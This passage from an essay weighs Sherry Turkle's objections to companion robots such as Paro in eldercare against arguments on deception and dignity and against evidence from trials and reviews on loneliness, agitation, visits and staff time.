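Turkle and Tufekci seem right about the cause, and Aronson doesn't really disagree; she says that rewarding care work properly would be a better solution, but expects that to happen slowly, if at all. An old woman who is alone now did not make the social choice and can't reverse it. Clifford Nass, a Stanford communication professor, asked the Los Angeles Times whether people were "simply letting ourselves off the hook" with robots, and then what else one could do for people with no other option.

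Turkle herself was sympathetic to this argument. She writes that her group sometimes got so discouraged in poorly funded homes that "we wanted to cast our lot with the robots". Residents were so desperate for someone to talk to that she became content for them to talk to a robot.

Turkle's better reply is that a home with robots may in future look less hard for other solutions. The Petrie-Flom Center (2019), Harvard's health law centre, grants that where human care is missing, few people think companion robots are worse than the status quo, but it raises the same worry about how people will come to see their duty to comfort one another.

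If an aide costs $15 an hour and a $6,000 Paro lasts five years, the price of the robot would buy about thirteen minutes of the aide's time a day. A home that buys one therefore gives up very little human company, unless its managers also decide that they can now do without some of the staff. Those staff cuts are the risk to watch for, and they could follow the purchase of a cheap robot as easily as an expensive one.

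People also want these machines for reasons other than a shortage of carers. Turkle told the Brazilian news agency Agência FAPESP about a man who would rather have a robot look after his elderly mother than hire a stranger. Better pay for carers would not change his mind, though he might feel differently if he met a good carer.

Mark Stephen Meadows made a more personal case in Robohub's *Nursing Grandma with a robot* (2014). He ran a company that sold talking software characters for healthcare, and admits that this biases him. His grandmother wore a wooden leg after a San Francisco cable car ran over her when she was about six. The family later put her in a nursing home because they lacked the time and money to look after her. They visited at weekends and bought her an electric wheelchair, which he decorated with sequins. He thinks a robot would have been one more aid of that kind. Turkle's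 fears remind him of a 1926 survey that asked whether the telephone was breaking up home life and the old practice of visiting friends.

This comparison is flawed because a telephone connects its user to another person and Paro does not. The telepresence robots he praises also connect people, by letting a distant relative or doctor see and talk to a patient through a machine in the room. Meadows's suggestion to treat robots like prescription drugs, with attention to doses, side effects and withdrawal, is better, and it concedes more to Turkle than Shibata does.

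### Families and staff

A 2010 New York Times report, reprinted in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, as *Circuitry with a feel for humanity*, opens with Millie Lesek phoning her daughter, Eileen Oldaker, from a nursing home in Pittsburgh. Lesek, who was probably in the early stages of dementia, was disoriented and distressed, and Oldaker could not calm her. Oldaker hung up, called the nurses' station and begged them to get Paro. Janet Walters, a staff member, asked Lesek to baby-sit the seal for a while. Lesek stroked it and told Walters not to rush back, because "he can stay the night".

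Turkle worries about relatives who use a robot to excuse themselves, but Oldaker asked for one after she had tried to comfort her mother and failed. A person sitting by the bed might have been better still, and someone did sit there for a few minutes. Walters may deserve some of the credit, since she brought the seal and thought of having Lesek baby-sit it, which gave Lesek a job to do.

Staff elsewhere describe similar uses. Eve Anthony, who helps run a day centre in Georgia, told the Los Angeles Times about a client so agitated that staff struggled to take her blood pressure or get her to eat, but who calms down when they hand her a Paro called Bentley. In The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal*, Kari Olson of the care provider Front Porch says her organisation has no easy solution for agitation in the middle of the night or for "sundowning", the confusion that gets worse towards evening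 in some people with dementia.

Wendy Moyle of Griffith University in Australia found that relatives of people with dementia loved Paro and did not think it demeaning, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal*. Relatives know the patients well, so their opinion should count for a lot. But a calm resident also makes life easier for relatives and staff, and Turkle's complaint is partly that their relief is mistaken for a benefit to the resident.

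### Deception and dignity

Among philosophers, Robert and Linda Sparrow came close to Turkle's view in 2006. They thought it unethical to substitute a robot's imitation of company for the real thing. They went further than Turkle in expecting that even robots for practical chores would leave old people with less human contact, because care homes under financial pressure would cut staff. Yamazaki (2023) classes worries about deception, unhealthy attachment and lost contact as deontological, meaning they rest on duties rather than consequences. That fits deception well enough, but the worry about lost contact is a prediction about consequences, which researchers could test by counting visits.

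Amanda Sharkey, who has often written on the subject with Noel Sharkey, weighs the claims for Paro's health benefits against the risks of deception, infantilisation and reduced social contact. She judges both by the capability approach, a theory of what people must be able to do and be to live lives worthy of human dignity. On this view, it matters what the seal lets a particular person do. Bentley probably adds to a woman's dignity if holding the seal calms her enough to eat lunch, but probably reduces it if staff hand her the seal so that she will stop asking for her daughter.

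Turja gives the clearest case of deception. At a 2017 conference, she heard Shibata give the example of a therapist who offered Paro to a restless patient and said, "Look who wanted to see you!" The patient stroked the seal and relaxed, then asked whether it had really wanted to see her. The therapist said yes. Turja, who likes Paro, thinks the therapist should have said something like "Well, it is a robot."

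She is surely right about that, since the patient had asked a sincere question and got a false answer. But the therapist told the lie, and a care home could forbid such lies and still keep the seal. Turja doubts that careful wording would solve the whole problem, because people readily mistake a robot pet for a living creature whatever anyone tells them.

Maja Mataric, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that if residents are deceived into thinking a robot cares about them, "I don't think that's necessarily bad." The alternative she gave was parking them in front of a television for hours. Turkle answered in the same article that "not everything that makes us feel good is actually good", which is true but doesn't show that this particular good feeling is bad.

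Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, questions whether anyone should demand authenticity from robots. People don't always demand it from each other. But patients usually know roughly what sort of performance a cheerful nurse is giving, and the patient in Turja's example did not.

Old people can speak for themselves on dignity, and some researchers have asked them. Lazar, Thompson and colleagues did so about robotic pets in 2016. Breazeal and colleagues let 69 people of different ages try voice-based machines and asked what they would want one to do. The older group was the most open to the technology, including its social functions, but disliked the idea of a machine suggesting that they eat something or take a nap. That group began at 50, so it included many people far younger than Miriam or Edna.

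## Do companion robots help old people, and do they replace human company?

Turkle's case studies had no comparison groups, but she also helped run an experiment that did. She published it in 2006 with Cory Kidd and Will Taggart, in the paper that Breazeal's group later cited. Over four months, about 23 residents of two Massachusetts nursing homes met in groups of three with a carer. Paro was switched on, switched off or absent.

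About a third of the residents became especially attached to the seal. The researchers also gave residents questionnaires but did not trust the answers because they were so extreme. The robot worked best when other people were there to join in, and the researchers recommended that residents share it.

This is more favorable to Paro than most of *Alone Together*, but it doesn't contradict the book. In the experiment, a carer sat with the residents, and the seal gave them all something to talk about. Turkle later objected to using robots in place of carers, and the experiment did not test that use. Her own results give her little reason to oppose a shared Paro in a lounge.

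### Does it matter whether the seal is switched on?

*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) reports an early randomised trial of Paro with 40 residents of a care home in Auckland, New Zealand. The trial assigned residents either to hour-long group sessions with Paro, twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the home's normal activities. According to their questionnaire answers, the residents who had Paro became less lonely than the others.

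*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 review, lists the other group's activities as crafts, films and bingo. It also reports no main effect on quality of life, with 17 people in each group. So Paro seems to have reduced loneliness more than those activities did, but the trial was very small.

The home also had a resident dog, but people talked to the robot and stroked it more than they did the dog. More of them also joined in conversations about the robot. They were presumably already used to the dog.

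Robinson's trial could not show which part of the experience helped. It might have been the robot's behaviour, the feel of its fur or the novelty of the sessions. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, separated some of these possibilities in what was then the largest trial of Paro. They recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Nine homes got Paro, ten got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine carried on as usual. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident the seal with a short scripted introduction and came back for it 15 minutes later. Assistants filmed some sessions but did not encourage anyone to play.

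A switched-off Paro has the same fur, face and weight as a working one, but it doesn't respond. If residents do equally well with either, they must be benefiting from something soft to hold, or from the visit, rather than from a seal that appears to have feelings. In Turkle's terms, people project onto the switched-off seal, while the working one invites them to engage with it.

Residents looked at the working seal more than at the switched-off one (an effect size of 0.61) and talked to it a little more (0.29). An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread between individuals; Moyle's group counts 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. But after ten weeks, residents with the working seal did not differ significantly in mood or agitation from those with the switched-off one. Compared with residents receiving usual care, those given Paro showed slightly more pleasure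 (0.20) and slightly less agitation on video (0.12). Staff questionnaires showed no difference in agitation between any of the groups, although many staff left them unfinished.

Some of the effect was novelty. In the first week, residents showed clearly more pleasure with the working seal than with the switched-off one (0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little lasting benefit from either version. They also saw more anger early on in a small group of residents. Some were angry because Paro had interrupted them or because other residents kept handling it, and others because an assistant took it away. This anger doesn't fit very well with Shibata and Coughlin's phrase "no negative side effects".

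Moyle and colleagues concluded that a care home with little money might use a soft toy instead of Paro. That seems reasonable, though their trial does not prove that the two seals work equally well. The estimate for pleasure still favoured the working one, so it may have a modest advantage.

The trial supports Turkle's account of how people respond to the robot, since residents looked and talked more when the seal reacted to them. It doesn't show that they did so because the seal seemed to have feelings. The working seal also moved and made noises, and a clockwork toy might draw just as much attention. The trial is also a poor guide to people like Jonathan, because most of the participants had severe dementia.

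If a stuffed seal gives residents most of the comfort that Paro does, a home can spend very little and avoid much of the deception Turkle complains about. That would also weaken the claim that residents need the robot. But a resident who gets nothing from a toy might still respond to a machine that calls for her attention, and average results can miss her response.

### What the newest reviews find

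Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) covered 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. Eleven of the trials used Paro, and 13 were with children rather than old people. Of seven outcomes, including depression, quality of life and agitation, only one showed a statistically significant benefit, a broad group of psychiatric symptoms that includes anxiety and delusions. That result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

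Kim and Jeon pooled four trials that measured agitation, the symptom Paro's advocates talk about most. All four trials used Paro. The average effect was 0.32, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.71, so the true average could be anywhere from zero to quite useful.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had reached a more positive conclusion a year earlier in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*. They found that robots significantly reduced agitation, with an effect of 0.36, but found no effect on depression or quality of life. Their estimate for agitation is nearly the same as Kim and Jeon's. The two reviews used partly different trials, and Kim and Jeon used a stricter method for pooling a handful of studies. Paro probably calms some people with dementia a little, but nobody has shown this firmly.

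Quality of life may get worse for some people. In a January 2026 review of dementia treatments, *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, two of seven robot studies found a significant improvement in quality of life, while another trial found a significant decline in its Paro group.

Shibata's comparison with sedatives is the best argument for Paro, but the evidence that homes using it give fewer drugs is thin. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review, lists two studies with evidence that Paro can reduce the need for medication. Petersen and colleagues reported less use of psychotropic drugs in a US trial of 61 people. But Kim and Jeon treat that trial with caution, because its table of depression scores doesn't match its summary.

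Loneliness matters more to the dispute with Turkle, and the reviews of it disagree. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older people and found a large reduction in loneliness, with an effect size of 0.59, but eleven of the studies had no control group. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, included only randomised trials, eight in all, and found a small improvement in depression but no significant effect on loneliness. Only three of the trials had measured loneliness, and the plausible effects ranged from an enormous reduction to a large increase. This result gives almost no information, so it should not count as evidence that the robots fail.

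Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They partly discount this, arguing that a robot is unlikely to make anyone dramatically lonelier. But any unpublished studies could simply have found that the robot made no difference. Turkle and her critics also disagree about whether a robot might leave someone lonelier in the long run, so a review can't just assume that it won't.

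The same review found larger benefits for people in institutions than for those living in their own homes. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash add that it's unclear whether any of the improvement lasts after the novelty wears off.

### Do relatives visit less?

Researchers have hardly tested Turkle's prediction that relatives will visit less. None of Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes concerns visits. In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies of talking robots and other talking software for older people without dementia. None of the studies measured social isolation with a validated scale. The participants reported how lonely they felt, and they could feel less lonely even if their relatives visited less often.

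This would not be hard to study. Many nursing homes ask visitors to sign in, so a trial could compare the number of visits before and after a robot arrives, and count visits over the same period in homes without one.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. The robot group became less socially isolated, as well as less lonely and depressed. This is slight, indirect evidence against Turkle, but two months is a short time for a family to change its habits.

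Robots that carry video calls, like the telepresence robots Meadows praised, are a different case. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* (2025) describes six weeks of such calls in a care home. It states that the calls did not replace actual visits, but this is part of its description of how the home used the robot, not a measured result. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) reports a Canadian study in which a resident was sad when researchers took a video-call robot away: "I have a friend and he left." The resident had liked "seeing people through him", but had apparently also come to see the robot itself as company.

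### Do residents talk to each other more?

*Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults*, by Chang, Šabanović and Huber, is the closest study of how people in a group behave around Paro. In 2012 they filmed weekly sessions with ten people with dementia at a retirement community in Bloomington, Indiana. At first the therapist put Paro in the middle of a small table, and the residents mostly looked at it or ignored it. In later sessions she carried it from person to person, stroked it in front of them and asked what they thought of it. They then began to handle it and were more willing to talk to one another.

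The setting and the other people present also affected how much residents talked to each other. One woman had sat beside another in more than three sessions without speaking to her, but when the group met outdoors on a sunny day, she chatted to her neighbour continuously while one or the other held the seal. The most spontaneous conversation between neighbours came in the one session attended by a talkative, funny resident who joked with Paro and the therapist.

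One participant became very animated about Paro whenever the therapist invited her to join in, but lost interest as soon as the robot moved on to someone else. She seems to have wanted the therapist's attention. Turkle had noticed the same thing when residents came to her sessions to see her assistants.

Chang and colleagues had no comparison group without Paro, so they can't say how much a ball or a photo album would have helped if used the same way. Their results support the 2006 experiment's finding that Paro works best with other people present. But the therapists ended up preferring to use it one to one. They gave it to a resident who didn't want to get out of bed, and a caregiver gave it to another who used to scream when the housekeeper changed her sheets. These are sensible uses, and the seal didn't replace a conversation in either case.

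### Does it save staff time?

If robots save staff time, a home might use that time for residents or might cut its staff. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested Paro in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put the seal on a table in the common room, announced that it was there and otherwise let residents interact with it on their own. For a month, some homes held one hour-long session a week and others held three. The study had no group without Paro.

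Among the 85 people in the final analysis, the burden that carers reported fell significantly more with three sessions than with one. The residents' symptoms also improved more, but the difference was not significant. The pandemic stopped the trial well short of its target of 147 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Carers supplied both sets of scores, and the homes knew how often they were getting the seal. Shibata is a co-author, though he had no part in choosing the homes or collecting and analysing the data.

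On this evidence, extra Paro sessions most clearly benefited the staff. Inoue and colleagues suggest that less burdened carers may have more patience for residents, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

James Wright, an ethnographer, watched a Japanese care home try out three kinds of robot, including Paro, and wrote *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). In an interview, AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, he describes the book as a study of attempts by Japan's government and robotics industry to automate a wide range of care tasks. "The care robots themselves required care," he writes in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* Staff had to move the machines, clean them, start them up, watch them in use, put them away and repeatedly explain them to residents.

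Turkle worries about robots that stand in for an absent carer. In Wright's account, the carer is present but busy with the robot, a kind of displacement that staff numbers would not show.

Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* gives a more favourable picture, based on survey data from hundreds of Japanese nursing homes. The researchers found no sign that robots pushed workers out. But they looked at care robots of all kinds, many of which help staff with practical jobs. A robot that helps lift residents may well save labour while a companion robot adds to it.

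Neither Wright nor the Stanford researchers found the staff cuts that Robert and Linda Sparrow feared. But Japanese homes are less likely to cut staff because they already can't find enough workers. Homes elsewhere that can hire people but are short of money have more reason to cut staff, and the Japanese evidence doesn't help much in predicting what they would do.

### What is in use in 2026

Some of Japan's robots have held up poorly. *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (Gulf Today, 2026) describes a visit to a facility where Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank has discontinued, was slumped in a corner. Staff rebooted it to lead an exercise class, and a human handler stood beside it doing the same movements. Some patients seemed drawn to a furry robot toy that responded to touch.

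Newer companion robots can talk, including ElliQ, the tabletop robot whose design principles Berlinger and colleagues examined. New York's State Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to residents, and in 2023 the office announced that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. The office was reporting on its own programme and had no comparison group, so the figure shows at most that users liked the robot. None of the 19 studies that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash pooled tested ElliQ.

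Hyodol is a South Korean talking robot in the form of a child-like doll, loosely similar to My Real Baby, that also reminds people to take their medicine. Independent findings on it are mixed. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* describes a study in which participants had a Hyodol for four months. At the end, some kept the doll and others returned it. An earlier pilot by the same researchers had found better medicine-taking and fewer depressive symptoms, but again without a control group. The 2026 scoping review describes another Hyodol study in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but not significantly.

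Some talking robots also put their users in touch with people. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in and around Tokyo with 73 people who lived alone and felt lonely. The robot, BOCCO emo, passed on conversations with relatives or human operators. Any benefit from a robot like this comes partly from human company.

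The research is well behind the technology. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Most of the others used machines far less capable of conversation than the chatbots anyone can now use on a phone. Better conversation might increase the benefits, but it also strengthens Turkle's worry that robots will substitute for people, which some older people share. In interviews in London and Osaka about a robot that used a language model, participants liked the idea of companionship but worried that it would replace human contact.

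Very few studies last long enough for the novelty of the robot to wear off. One exception, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), followed five Japanese women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each had a small talking robot called RoBoHoN at home for a year and a half. Their scores on psychological tests did not consistently improve, but they said they enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of the five wanted to keep it.
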